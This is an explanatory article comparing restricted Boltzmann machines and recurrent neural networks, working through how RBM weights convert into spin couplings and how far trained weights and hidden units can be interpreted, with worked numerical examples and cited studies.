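# Do neural networks that are easier to interpret perform worse? Restricted Boltzmann machines and recurrent networks compared

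## What are the two networks, and what does it mean to read one?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units, with adjustable numbers called weights on the connections between them. Training changes the weights until the function performs some task well. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) and the recurrent neural network (RNN) are two types of neural network. Each weight in an RBM connects one variable in the data, such as a pixel, to one auxiliary unit. An RNN processes the data one element at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier elements in a vector called the hidden state, which it updates at every step.

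RBMs are often described as easier to interpret and RNNs as more powerful. A similar belief is found across machine learning, that a model people can understand must be less accurate. These two networks allow a fairly direct test of that belief because physicists have used both to describe the same quantum systems, and for some of those systems they can check the results against nearly exact calculations.

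### One task for both networks

Both networks can assign a probability to every string of N binary variables. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) represents the state of a population of neurons in a rodent's hippocampus at one moment as such a string, with each neuron either silent (0) or active (1). A string can also represent a black-and-white image or a row of atomic magnets that each point up or down.

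Thirty variables already have more than a billion possible strings, so nobody can list all the probabilities for a system of useful size. A network replaces the list with a formula that contains far fewer numbers. This works only if the distribution has some structure to exploit. In *Recurrent Neural Network Wave Functions*, Hibat-Allah, Ganahl and colleagues (2020) note that researchers usually assume real-world data has such structure, and that the assumption carries over to the physical states in the paper.

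### The restricted Boltzmann machine

An RBM has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units. Each visible unit stands for one variable in the data. The hidden units, which don't stand for any variable in the data, are there to make the visible units depend on one another. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Representations of Surface Code with Boundaries, Defects, Domain Walls* (2018), Smolensky invented the RBM in 1986 as a particular kind of Boltzmann machine, a network whose probability rule comes from statistical physics.

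Write v for the values of the visible units and h for those of the hidden units, each value being +1 or −1. The RBM gives every joint setting an energy:

E(v, h) = −a·v − b·h − h·W·v

The vectors a and b are biases, which push single units towards +1 or −1. The matrix W holds the weights. Its entry W_ij joins hidden unit i to visible unit j, and a positive value lowers the energy when the two units agree. The Boltzmann distribution turns energy into probability:

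p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Settings with lower energy are more probable.

The data contain only v, so the probability of a string is the sum of p(v, h) over all settings of h. With M hidden units that sum has 2^M terms, but it collapses into a product, because the hidden units have no connections to each other and each contributes a factor of its own. Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, give the resulting form, which for probabilities reads:

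p(v) = (1/Z) · exp(a·v) · ∏_i 2 cosh(b_i + Σ_j W_ij v_j)

In a restricted Boltzmann machine with two visible units, one hidden unit, no biases and both weights equal to 1, the hidden unit contributes a factor of 2 cosh(2), about 7.5, when the visible units agree and 2 cosh(0) = 2 when they differ. Each of the two agreeing strings has a probability of 0.395 and each of the two differing strings has a probability of 0.105, so the visible units are correlated even though no connection joins them.

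Dawid and colleagues describe the RBM as having two fully connected layers, meaning that every visible unit connects to every hidden unit. Units within the same layer are not connected, which is the restriction in the name. An unrestricted Boltzmann machine is fully connected in a stronger sense, because every unit connects to every other unit. With ten visible and five hidden units, the RBM has 50 connections and the unrestricted machine has 105.

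A physicist can also treat the hidden units as extra magnets and the weights W_ij as the strengths of their interactions with the real magnets. RBMs are considered readable largely because this picture lets researchers convert trained weights into interactions between the variables of the data.

### The recurrent neural network

An RNN is an autoregressive model, one that writes the probability of a whole string as a product of the probabilities of each element given the earlier ones:

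P(x) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_N | x_1, …, x_(N−1))

The identity holds for any distribution, and the network's job is to supply the factors. In the simplest version, which Hibat-Allah and colleagues set out, it computes a new hidden state at step n:

h_n = f(W[h_(n−1); x_(n−1)] + b)

The square brackets stack the old hidden state and the latest element into one vector, and f is a non-linear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each entry. A second formula, y_n = S(U h_n + c), turns the hidden state into two probabilities, one for each value that x_n might take. The softmax function S makes them positive and ensures they sum to 1. An RNN could reproduce the two-variable example above by giving the first variable even odds and the second a 0.79 probability of matching it.

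The letter h conventionally stands for a set of random binary variables in an RBM and a list of real numbers in an RNN. The weights and the earlier elements of the sequence completely determine the RNN's numbers.

The RNN normally uses the same W at every step, so the number of parameters does not depend on the length of the string. For a chain of 1,000 spins, Hibat-Allah and colleagues used an RNN with a hidden state of 50 numbers and about 8,000 parameters. An RBM has N × M weights, so for the same chain it reaches that count with only eight hidden units. The main setting on an RNN is the length of its hidden state, which *Geometry-Induced Long-Range Correlations in Recurrent Neural Network Quantum States* (2026) describes as controlling the network's expressivity. The simple update has trouble linking distant elements because the training signal between them tends to vanish or explode,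 so researchers usually replace it with a gated version, which regulates how much of the old state is kept at each step.

Each factor in the product sums to 1, so P(x) does too, and an RNN needs no partition function. To generate a string, a researcher draws x_1, feeds it back in, draws x_2, and so on, and each string is independent of the last. For a large RBM, the partition function is infeasible to compute, so researchers draw strings with a Markov chain. In one common method, they start from a string, propose a small change such as flipping one variable, and accept or reject it according to the ratio of the new string's probability to the old one's, in which Z cancels. Successive strings resemble one another, and Dawid and colleagues warn that the chain can stay stuck in one region when the probability is concentrated in several separate ones.

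### Why quantum physicists use both

In the simplest case, a spin is a quantum magnet that is measured as either up or down along a chosen axis. A system of N spins therefore has 2^N configurations, each a binary string. The wave function assigns each configuration a complex number, called its coefficient, whose squared magnitude is the probability that a measurement finds the spins in that configuration. Dawid and colleagues estimate that storing the coefficients for just 60 spins would take about 18 exabytes. A standard problem in the field is finding the ground state, which is the state with the lowest energy.

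A neural quantum state is a neural network that gives the wave-function coefficient of each configuration, so a manageable set of weights replaces the full list of coefficients. Carleo and Troyer introduced the method in 2017 with an RBM, according to the review *From Architectures to Applications* (Lange, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2024). Researchers can search for a ground state without data by adjusting the weights to lower the energy, because no trial wave function can have a lower energy than the true ground state.

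Unlike probabilities, coefficients can be negative or complex. For an important class of systems, however, the ground state has only positive coefficients, so each is the square root of a probability that either network can provide. For other systems, physicists can give an RBM complex weights or add an output to an RNN for the phase, which is the coefficient's angle in the complex plane.

Physicists took up RNNs mostly for normalisation and sampling. In *U(1) symmetric recurrent neural networks for quantum state reconstruction*, Morawetz, De Vlugt and colleagues (2020) worked on a related problem, recovering a quantum state from measurements. They call the RBM the best-studied generative model for that purpose, and say they tried autoregressive alternatives because it lacks a normalised probability. They do not give readability as a motive. *Quantum Geometric Tensor Preconditioning for Stable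 Training of Recurrent Neural Quantum States* (2026) still says that autoregressive sampling makes RNN wave functions stand out.

### What "interpretable" and "powerful" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". He argued that the word covers several distinct ideas, that researchers use it as if its meaning were obvious, and that any claim about it should start with a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by Lipton's categories. When people compare RBMs with RNNs, they use the word for at least three different abilities.

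Reading the parameters means attaching a meaning to each trained weight. Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The RBM suits this kind of reading because W_ij always applies to the same variable in the data, such as the seventh spin. *Equivalence of restricted Boltzmann machines and tensor network states* (2017) describes an RBM trained on handwritten digits, whose weights contain information about pen strokes. An RNN applies its W at every position, so no entry belongs to a particular spin or pair of spins. Lipton's caution about weights applies to both networks, though. He points out that even in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

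Reading the internal states means working out what the values inside the network represent while it processes a given input. An RNN gives researchers much to analyze because its hidden state has to hold whatever the network uses from earlier elements of the sequence. This work is usually post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply analysis tools after training, whereas built-in interpretability comes from the form of the architecture. Lipton grants that post-hoc methods need not reduce predictive performance, and he warns that they can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong.

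The strictest requirement is that a person can predict the network's behaviour by hand, taking the input and the parameters and stepping through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Small versions of both networks would meet this requirement, but neither does at the sizes physicists use. A simple RNN with a hidden state of 50 numbers needs 2,600 multiplications per spin just to update that state. The RBM is harder to simulate in one respect, because the exact probability of even one string depends on Z, which requires a sum over all 2^N strings. Size can matter more than the type of model, and Lipton notes that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

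"Powerful" is similarly vague, and can refer to expressive power or performance. Expressive power is the set of functions or distributions that an architecture can represent with a given number of parameters. Performance is how well a network does on a task, measured for example by the likelihood of held-out data or the error in the ground-state energy. Lange and colleagues observe that a neural quantum state may be expressive enough to represent a ground state even if training fails to find it. An inaccurate energy is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can represent.

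### How physicists state the comparison

The review by Lange and colleagues includes a table that lists the features of each architecture. It describes RBMs as "well studied, e.g. in terms of expressivity; interpretability" and autoregressive networks, the family that includes RNNs, as offering "perfect sampling". The table lists these as attractions and doesn't show a trade-off between them. Perfect sampling means drawing independent samples from the model's own distribution, which will be the wrong distribution if the RNN is badly trained. The review's section on RBMs discusses expressivity, entanglement and applications, but gives no argument that RBMs are interpretable.

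Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, go further and score families of models for interpretability on a five-point scale.

| Model | Score out of 5 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 5 | clear mathematical framework |
| Decision trees | 4 | rules are easy to extract |
| RBM | 3 | two-layer structure without connections inside a layer |
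| Reservoir computing | 3 | fixed internal weights, trained output layer |
| Unrestricted Boltzmann machine | 2 | "fully connected and stochastic nature" |
| Generative models, including autoregressive ones | 2 | built to replicate data, not to explain decisions |
| Neural networks in general | 1 | many layers and parameters |

The scores are the authors' judgements, each supported by a few sentences of reasoning but no measurements. They are also slightly inconsistent. Autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their input, get 3 in the review's figure and 2 in its text. RNNs have no score of their own, but they would get 1 as neural networks and 2 as autoregressive generators. Reservoir computing, which uses a recurrent network with random, untrained internal weights, gets 3, the same as the RBM.

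The review rates Boltzmann machines as less readable because they are fully connected. It gives the RBM an extra point because the RBM lacks some of those connections.

Wetzel and colleagues add that RBMs can capture entanglement and quantum correlations, which they argue makes the hidden units interpretable in physical terms. This inference is doubtful, because a network may represent correlations that a person cannot read from it. Physicists also describe both networks in nearly the same words. In *Investigating ultrafast quantum magnetism with machine learning* (2019), the weights W_ij of an RBM serve "to describe correlations" between the spins, and in *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* (2025), the hidden state of an RNN "encodes correlations between the sites".

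Dawid and colleagues, however, write that neural quantum states in general "suffer from an interpretability problem", and they make no exception for the RBM. As an example of progress, they cite a modified RBM whose designers added explicit correlation terms, so that the size of the trained parameters shows which correlations matter most for the problem.

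## How do the weights of an RBM turn into correlations?

Each weight in an RBM connects a visible unit to a hidden unit, so a single weight doesn't describe a relation between two spins. Removing the hidden units from the formula leaves terms that link the visible units to each other. These terms are the couplings, the direct interactions in the energy function. Correlations, the tendencies of spins to take related values, result from all the couplings together.

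### Removing the hidden units

In the earlier formula for p(v), each hidden unit contributes a factor of 2 cosh θ_i, which is the sum of exp(h_i θ_i) over its two values. Here θ_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij v_j is the unit's total input. Taking the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum:

ln p(v) = a·v + Σ_i ln(2 cosh θ_i) − ln Z

The next step is to rewrite this logarithm as a sum of products of spins. N spins have 2^N configurations and 2^N different products, which is exactly enough to reproduce any function of the spins:

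ln p(v) = constant + Σ_j H_j v_j + Σ_(j<k) J_jk v_j v_k + Σ_(j<k<l) J_jkl v_j v_k v_l + …

The field H_j pushes spin j towards +1 or −1. A positive pair coupling J_jk favours configurations in which spins j and k agree, and a negative one favours those in which they differ. A positive triple coupling J_jkl favours configurations in which the product of the three spins is +1, and a negative one favours those in which it is −1. Z affects only the constant term, so researchers can calculate the couplings of an RBM even when they cannot calculate Z.

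When the weights are small, a Taylor expansion gives the pair couplings almost immediately. Write x for the weighted sum Σ_j W_ij v_j. Then

ln 2 cosh(b_i + x) ≈ ln 2 cosh b_i + x tanh b_i + ½ x² sech² b_i

and the square of x contains the term 2 W_ij W_ik v_j v_k. Adding up the contributions of all the hidden units gives

J_jk ≈ Σ_i sech²(b_i) W_ij W_ik

Two spins tend to agree if their weights to the same hidden unit have the same sign, and to differ if the signs are opposite. The strength of this effect also depends on the hidden unit's bias, through the factor sech²(b_i). The factor is 1 for an unbiased unit and about 0.01 for one with a bias of 3, because a unit that rarely changes its value does little to link the spins attached to it. Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, derived the same result for hidden units of any type,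 with the variance of the unconnected hidden unit in place of sech²(b_i). They note that the couplings in a Hopfield network have the same form. In that classic model of memory, each coupling is a sum over stored patterns, and here each hidden unit's weights act as one pattern.

The exact coupling J_jk is the average of v_j v_k ln p(v) over all 2^N configurations, weighted equally, because every other product in the expansion averages to zero. *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical way to compute this for large N. In each hidden unit's contribution, the spins other than j and k enter only through a sum of their weights with random signs. With many spins this sum roughly follows a normal distribution, so a pair coupling needs one numerical integral per hidden unit instead of a sum over 2^N terms. The approximation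 can break down if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

### A chain of three spins

In the earlier example, with two visible units joined to one unbiased hidden unit by weights of 1, the coupling is half the logarithm of the ratio between the factors for agreeing and differing spins:

J_12 = ½ ln(cosh 2 / cosh 0) = 0.66

The small-weight formula gives 1, about 50% more than the exact value, so a weight of 1 is too large for the formula to be accurate. With weights of 0.3, the formula gives 0.090 and the exact value is 0.085.

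If two spins are each up half the time, their correlation is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. For an isolated pair with coupling J, the correlation is tanh J, which here is 0.58, the same as the difference between the earlier probabilities, 0.79 − 0.21.

If we add a third spin and a second hidden unit, also unbiased, with weights of 1 to spins 2 and 3, those two spins have the same coupling of 0.66. Spins 1 and 3 have no coupling because no hidden unit connects to both, but they are correlated because each tends to match spin 2. Their correlation is 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.34, so they agree in 67% of configurations.

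A researcher could tell this indirect link from a direct one by looking only at configurations in which spin 2 is up. The correlation between spins 1 and 3 disappears there, because each is up with probability 0.79 regardless of the other. If they were directly coupled, they would still be correlated.

Conversely, two spins can be coupled but uncorrelated. A third hidden unit with weights of 0.66 to spin 1 and −0.66 to spin 3 gives those two spins a coupling of −0.35. This exactly cancels the indirect effect through spin 2, so a table of correlations would not reveal the coupling.

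However, a coupling is direct only relative to the variables in the data. If nobody had recorded spin 2 in the original chain, an RBM trained on spins 1 and 3 alone would correctly reproduce their correlation of 0.34, and the conversion would give them a coupling of 0.35. Summing out an unrecorded spin is the same calculation as summing out a hidden unit, and in both cases the remaining variables acquire a coupling. Lipton's warning that a weight depends on what else the model includes also applies to couplings.

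In larger systems with many loops, researchers can no longer calculate correlations by simple multiplication. They usually have to draw samples from the RBM with a Markov chain and measure the correlations in those samples. They rarely train an RBM to find correlations, which they could have measured in the original data, so the new information they get from training is the couplings.

### Triple couplings

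A hidden unit connected to three spins can create an interaction that no set of pair couplings reproduces. Take weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 1:

| Spins up | Number of configurations | Input to hidden unit | ln cosh of input | Product v_1 v_2 v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.307 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.325 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 1.325 | −1 |

The triple coupling is the average of the product of the last two columns over the eight configurations:

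J_123 = (3.307 − 3 × 1.325 + 0 − 1.325) / 8 = −0.25

The same method gives 0.41 for each pair coupling and 0.41 for each field.

The triple coupling makes the interaction between spins 1 and 2 depend on spin 3. When spin 3 is down, it cancels the bias, and the hidden unit acts on spins 1 and 2 as in the two-spin example. Their interaction is then 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.66. When spin 3 is up, it pushes the hidden unit further towards +1, so the other two spins influence it less, and their interaction falls to 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. Without the bias, the triple coupling would be zero, because ln cosh has the same value for an input and its negative.

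The small-weight expansion is less useful here because it gives a triple coupling of −0.64, which has the right sign but is more than twice the correct size.

The size of a coupling also depends on whether units take the values 0 and 1 or −1 and +1. With 0 and 1, a pair coupling describes how two variables interact when all the others are 0, while with −1 and +1 it describes their interaction averaged over the others' values. In the three-spin example, the first coupling reflects only the case with spin 3 down, and the second averages 0.66 and 0.16. If there are only pair couplings, the two conventions agree apart from a factor of four and a shift in the fields, but part of a triple coupling in one convention becomes a pair coupling in the other. The choice of values affects how accurately researchers can recover couplings from a trained RBM.

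### Can a trained RBM recover known couplings?

The algebra above gives the couplings of the RBM, which may differ from those of the system that produced the data. To test this, researchers simulate a system with known couplings, train an RBM on the configurations, convert its weights into couplings and compare them with the known ones.

Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, did this for the Ising model, a grid of spins in which only neighbours interact. They used an 8 × 8 grid, 64 hidden units and 100,000 configurations at each of 13 temperatures from 1.8 to 3.0. The true coupling between neighbours is 1 divided by the temperature, so it ranged from 0.56 to 0.33. At every temperature the recovered couplings formed two separate groups, one around zero for spins that aren't neighbours and one around the true value for those that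 are. Early in training, the RBM also coupled spins that aren't neighbours, but these couplings faded almost to nothing by the end. The average neighbour coupling agreed with the true value within its error bar. This is a fairly lenient test, because the error bar was the spread among individual couplings, and a wider spread makes agreement easier. Training on a 16 × 16 grid was much slower, and the energy and susceptibility of that RBM had not reached their correct values when training ended.

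The formula used by Cossu and colleagues uses the 0 and 1 convention, then divides the result by four to convert it to ±1. This is correct if the trained RBM contains only pair couplings. In the three-spin example, it would give a pair coupling of 0.66 instead of the true 0.41. Trained RBMs nearly always contain some higher-order couplings because they learn from limited samples and fit some of the noise.

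Bulso and Roudi derived an exact formula for the couplings of every order when units take the values 0 and 1. They checked it on RBMs with 10 visible and 15 hidden units and random weights, drawing 512,000 samples from each. The frequencies of the configurations matched the probabilities calculated from the couplings. This confirms the algebra, but as Decelle and colleagues note, it doesn't test whether training finds the right couplings.

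Decelle and colleagues ran a wider set of tests with their ±1 formula. In the simplest, 50 spins formed a ring with a coupling of 0.2 between neighbours, and the RBM had 100 hidden units. In another, 49 spins formed a 7 × 7 grid in which each coupling was randomly +0.2 or −0.2. The error in the table is the typical size of the mistakes relative to the true couplings, so a value of 1 means the mistakes were as large overall as the couplings.

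| Training samples | Error, ring of 50 spins | Error, 7 × 7 grid with mixed signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Most of the error with 1,000 samples comes from noise in the data. A correlation measured from 1,000 samples has noise of about 0.03, and only 50 of the ring's 1,225 pairs of spins interact. A rough calculation from this noise alone gives errors of 0.78, 0.25 and 0.08 for the three sample sizes, close to what Decelle and colleagues found. With 10,000 samples, their RBM did about as well on the ring as a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, which had the advantage of the correct form because it contains only fields and pair couplings. Even when the RBM's coupling strengths were inaccurate, its largest couplings were always between spins that interacted.

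They also tested triple couplings, using a ring of 51 spins with additional interactions among sets of three spins spaced 17 places apart. The RBM found the right triples and their coupling strength from 10,000 samples. It learned the pair couplings before the triple couplings.

On the same trained RBMs, the ±1 formula identified the links more clearly than Cossu and colleagues' formula and gave more accurate strengths. This needn't contradict the earlier success, since Decelle and colleagues used 10,000 samples for the comparison, while Cossu and colleagues had used 100,000. Decelle and colleagues also tried Bulso and Roudi's formula on data from a model with 0 and 1 variables, where it ought to work perfectly. It picked out the right pairs but got their strengths wrong, and it produced fields and large triple couplings that did not exist in the model. Their explanation is that a high-order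 coupling between 0 and 1 variables affects only the configurations in which all of those variables are 1. Such configurations are rare, so a large false coupling barely worsens the fit. They got better results by calculating the ±1 couplings and converting them to couplings between 0 and 1 variables, even though their conversion ignored higher-order terms.

Readability and performance on held-out data went together for an RBM trained on only 1,000 samples from a ring with stronger couplings. The likelihood of the training data kept rising while the recovered couplings became less accurate, but the likelihood of held-out data peaked near the point where the couplings were most accurate.

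Decelle and colleagues also deliberately trained an RBM with Markov chains that were too short, starting from random configurations and running for only ten steps. When they sampled the trained RBM in the same way, the samples had the correct energy, magnetisation, susceptibility and specific heat. But the couplings were poor and included weak links between spins that did not interact. An RBM can therefore generate convincing samples with a particular procedure even when its energy function describes the wrong system.

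Couplings can also be obtained without an RBM. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, defined them independently of any model. Two variables interact if switching one from 0 to 1 changes the effect of switching the other, with all remaining variables held at 0. The version for n variables combines 2^n terms. From this definition they derived the RBM's couplings of every order without the series expansion that Cossu and colleagues had needed. They could also use it to estimate interactions directly from data. On simulated Ising configurations, their method recovered the couplings between neighbours and correctly found no triple or quadruple couplings. On a second simulated model, it recovered couplings among four spins.

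It is hard to find enough samples in which every variable outside the pair is 0. If 50 variables were independent and each was 0 half the time, the other 48 would all be 0 in about one in 280 trillion samples. The method becomes practical when a researcher knows, or can work out, that most variables don't directly influence the pair and can be ignored. An RBM doesn't need this information in advance, but the accuracy of its couplings depends on how well it is trained.

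### Other hidden units and other kinds of data

Hidden units don't have to be binary. The activation function, which relates a hidden unit's input to its typical value, determines which couplings are possible. If the hidden units are linear, which means they can take any real value and follow a normal distribution, then J_jk = Σ_i W_ij W_ik exactly and all higher couplings are zero. Bulso and Roudi showed that an activation function either limits the RBM to pair couplings, whatever its weights, or allows couplings of every order.

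An RBM with linear hidden units is the easiest to convert into couplings, although many different sets of weights give the same couplings. Bulso and Roudi trained RBMs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each pixel reduced to black or white. With fewer than about 400 hidden units, the linear RBM surprisingly gave held-out images a higher likelihood than the non-linear versions, but it stopped improving at about 100. They concluded that pair couplings capture much of the variation in the images. The non-linear RBMs also had mostly low-order couplings, and the small-weight formula was accurate for nearly all of them.

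Decelle and colleagues found that distinct digits were hard to generate with a Boltzmann machine that has only pair couplings, but easy with an ordinary RBM that has a similar number of parameters. They could still extract a full table of pair couplings from the RBM, so they argue that it is as interpretable as the pairwise model. The digits have no known couplings to compare with the extracted ones, so this example shows only that the conversion is possible. Calculating every higher coupling soon becomes impractical, because the 784 pixels of an MNIST image form about 307,000 pairs, 80 million triples and 16 billion sets of four.

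Many scientific datasets have variables with more than two values. A position in a protein, for example, can hold any of 20 amino acids. Physicists call these Potts variables, and Decelle and colleagues noted that their formula could not yet handle them. Bonnaire, Catania and colleagues (2025) report in *On the role of non-linear latent features in bipartite generative neural networks* that researchers have since extended the conversion to Potts variables and used it to recover known models.

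The most recent tests are less encouraging about what RBMs learn. In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, di Sarra and Roudi (2026) trained RBMs with three visible and four hidden units, using 0 and 1 variables. The networks were small enough to calculate every probability exactly, so neither a shortage of samples nor a badly mixed Markov chain could explain a failure. One target distribution had fields of about 0.9, pair couplings of about 0.3 and a triple coupling of about 0.1. The RBMs matched this distribution very closely, but their fields were too large, and errors in the other couplings made up for this.

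The other target had a triple coupling of about 1 and nothing else. Every RBM came within about 2% of the best possible cross-entropy, yet had learned almost pure fields, which treat the three variables as independent. The scores were good because the interaction barely affects cross-entropy. If the triple coupling is exactly 1, a model with no interactions misses the best score by 1.9%.

Decelle and colleagues did recover triple couplings, perhaps partly because of the difference in convention. Fields can reproduce the effect of a triple coupling between 0 and 1 variables, which makes each variable more likely to be 1, but not that of one between ±1 spins, which leaves each spin up half the time. Training time may matter too. Di Sarra and Roudi stopped after 2,500 passes at a learning rate of 0.001, while Decelle and colleagues continued for about 100,000 updates at a rate of 0.1 and saw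 triple couplings emerge late.

Di Sarra and Roudi favour a different explanation. They show that weights producing a pure triple coupling exist, but argue that training is unlikely to find them because they are rare. In RBMs with random weights, low-order couplings are nearly always stronger than high-order ones. The exception is an RBM whose weights are large or vary widely and whose hidden units are exponential, meaning that their typical value grows exponentially with the input. When training started with weights in that range and eight hidden units, the exponential RBM came much closer to the true triple coupling than RBMs with step or rectified linear units, which are more common. It also fitted the distribution much better.

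## When do RBM weights stop being readable?

Converting weights into couplings adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, so it can work even if no single weight means anything. Researchers often also look at the weights of one hidden unit to work out what it stands for, such as a pen stroke or a group of neurons that fire together. This question may have no good answer, because RBMs lack identifiability, which means that different parameter settings can yield the same distribution.

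### Different weights, same distribution

Two hidden units can swap all their weights and biases without changing the distribution, because the order of the factors 2 cosh θ_i in p(v) doesn't matter. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias also changes nothing, because cosh θ_i = cosh(−θ_i). An RBM with eight hidden units therefore has 8! × 2^8, or about 10 million, equivalent settings. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because a researcher can still see which spins a unit connects to and whether two of its weights have the same sign.

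Weak weights create a more serious ambiguity. If the hidden units have no biases, the small-weight formula for the coupling between spins j and k becomes Σ_i W_ij W_ik. This is the dot product of two vectors, one listing spin j's weights to the hidden units and the other listing spin k's. Applying the same rotation to all these vectors changes the weights but not the dot products. If the hidden units are linear, the rotation leaves the distribution unchanged at any weight strength. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, conclude that the weights of such a network cannot be interpreted separately.

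The chain of three spins, with original weights of 0.3 and a rotation of 45 degrees, shows how misleading single weights can be.

| Setting | Hidden unit | Weight to spin 1 | Weight to spin 2 | Weight to spin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Original | B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rotated | A | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Rotated | B | 0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |

With the original weights, each hidden unit represents one link of the chain. After the rotation, unit A connects to all three spins and unit B connects to spins 1 and 3, which aren't coupled in the chain. But the rotation barely changes the exact couplings, which go from 0.085 to 0.081 for pairs 1–2 and 2–3, and from 0 to −0.007 for pair 1–3. These changes are smaller than the noise in correlations measured from 10,000 samples, so training on that much data could easily produce either set of weights.

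Stronger weights reduce the ambiguity, because ln(2 cosh θ) is close to a parabola only for small θ. If the original weights are 1, the same rotation changes the couplings from 0.66, 0.66 and 0 to 0.53, 0.53 and −0.24, and the two settings are easy to tell apart from data. Individual weights are therefore arbitrary in linear units, which are the easiest to convert into couplings, but may be meaningful in non-linear units, which make the couplings more complicated.

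### What one hidden unit can stand for

Tubiana and colleagues give a reason to read hidden units even when the couplings are available. Whether the data form clusters, or whether large groups of variables change together, is hard to tell from a table of couplings. A hidden unit connected to such a group could show this directly.

The test of this idea used lattice proteins, which are simulated chains of 27 amino acids that can fold onto a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 103,406 ways. The training data were 36,000 sequences that each fold into the same chosen shape with a probability above 99.5%. Because that shape is known, we also know which amino acids touch and interact.

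An RBM can use its hidden units in three ways, depending on the size and sparsity of the weights, the number of hidden units and their activation function.

| Regime | Hidden units active for a typical string | What one unit's weights show |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | about one, strongly | a typical example, like the centre of a cluster |
| Intricate | most of them, weakly | nothing simple |
| Compositional | several, strongly, out of many | a part that appears in many different strings |

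The regimes arise because hidden units affect one another through the visible units they share. Hidden units that share many visible units tend to suppress each other. If each unit also strongly reinforces its own activity, one becomes strongly active and the others stay inactive, which produces prototypes. If suppression dominates, all the units are only weakly active. When each hidden unit connects to just a few visible units, the hidden units overlap little, so several can be strongly active at once.

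Ordinary training on the lattice proteins led to the intricate regime. Tubiana and colleagues reached the compositional regime by adding a penalty that drives most of the weights towards zero. In an RBM with 100 hidden units, 49 focused on a pair of positions in the chain, and 47 of those pairs were in contact. Only 28 of the 351 possible pairs are in contact, so about four of the 49 would be in contact by chance. Another 18 units focused on three positions, and 16 of these triples matched the structure.

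The hidden units still don't correspond one-to-one with the interactions. More units focus on contacts than there are contacts, so some units must share a contact. For example, two units focus on positions 3 and 26. One responds to opposite electric charges, and the other distinguishes charged amino acids from water-repelling ones. Another unit links positions 1 and 26, which are far apart in the chosen shape and often have the same charge. They touch in a competing shape, and matching charges make that shape less stable. This unit reflects a real constraint on the sequences, but a researcher who assumed that every strong connection was a contact would misinterpret it.

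Tubiana and colleagues also used the units to design sequences. They fixed the value of the unit that covers positions 1 and 26 and drew new sequences from the RBM. Fixing this value controlled the arrangement of charges, as expected from the unit's weights. The designed sequences differed from their nearest neighbour in the training data at about 40% of positions and still had a high probability of folding correctly. Designing sequences this way gives better evidence of a unit's meaning than the appearance of its weights, because it tests a prediction.

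As the penalty grew stronger, the likelihood of held-out sequences fell only slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the hidden units could no longer cover all the important interactions. Tubiana and colleagues infer that many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and that the penalty selects one that people can read. They expect the penalty to reduce performance more when the samples cluster around a few prototypes, because sparse weights fit such data poorly.

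Readability also depends on the number of hidden units. With one hidden unit, the weights covered the whole chain and resembled the strongest overall pattern of correlation in the data. The weights became more localised as the number of units rose to between 50 and 100. Beyond 100, the extra units mostly duplicated existing ones, so a larger RBM was no easier to read.

### Removing hidden units one at a time

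Lattice proteins suit this approach because their interactions are local. Physicists have looked for similar structure in RBMs that represent quantum states, where a single pattern may extend over the whole system. One tool is ablation, removing a unit or connection to measure what it contributes.

Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026), in *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, studied RBMs representing rings of spins in which neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. They scored each hidden unit by how closely its weights followed an alternating pattern of positive and negative values. In a ring of four spins with eight hidden units, the weights of two units alternated clearly. Removing one of these, which scored 0.735 out of 1, changed the energy by more than 50% and destroyed the alternating correlations between the spins. In a ring of eight spins with 16 hidden units, several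 units mattered and none dominated.

They also ran the opposite test, keeping one hidden unit and removing all the others. No single unit reproduced the alternating correlations in either ring, even when its own weights alternated. A unit's weights can therefore suggest what it contributes, but they don't show that it could produce the correlations by itself.

The two small rings are weak evidence because it is unclear how well training worked. Mummaneni and Sajjan say both energies are within 1% of the exact values, and they report −1.061 per spin for four spins and −1.01 for eight. The exact values in their units are −0.5 and −0.456, and no single change of units makes both reported values match the exact ones.

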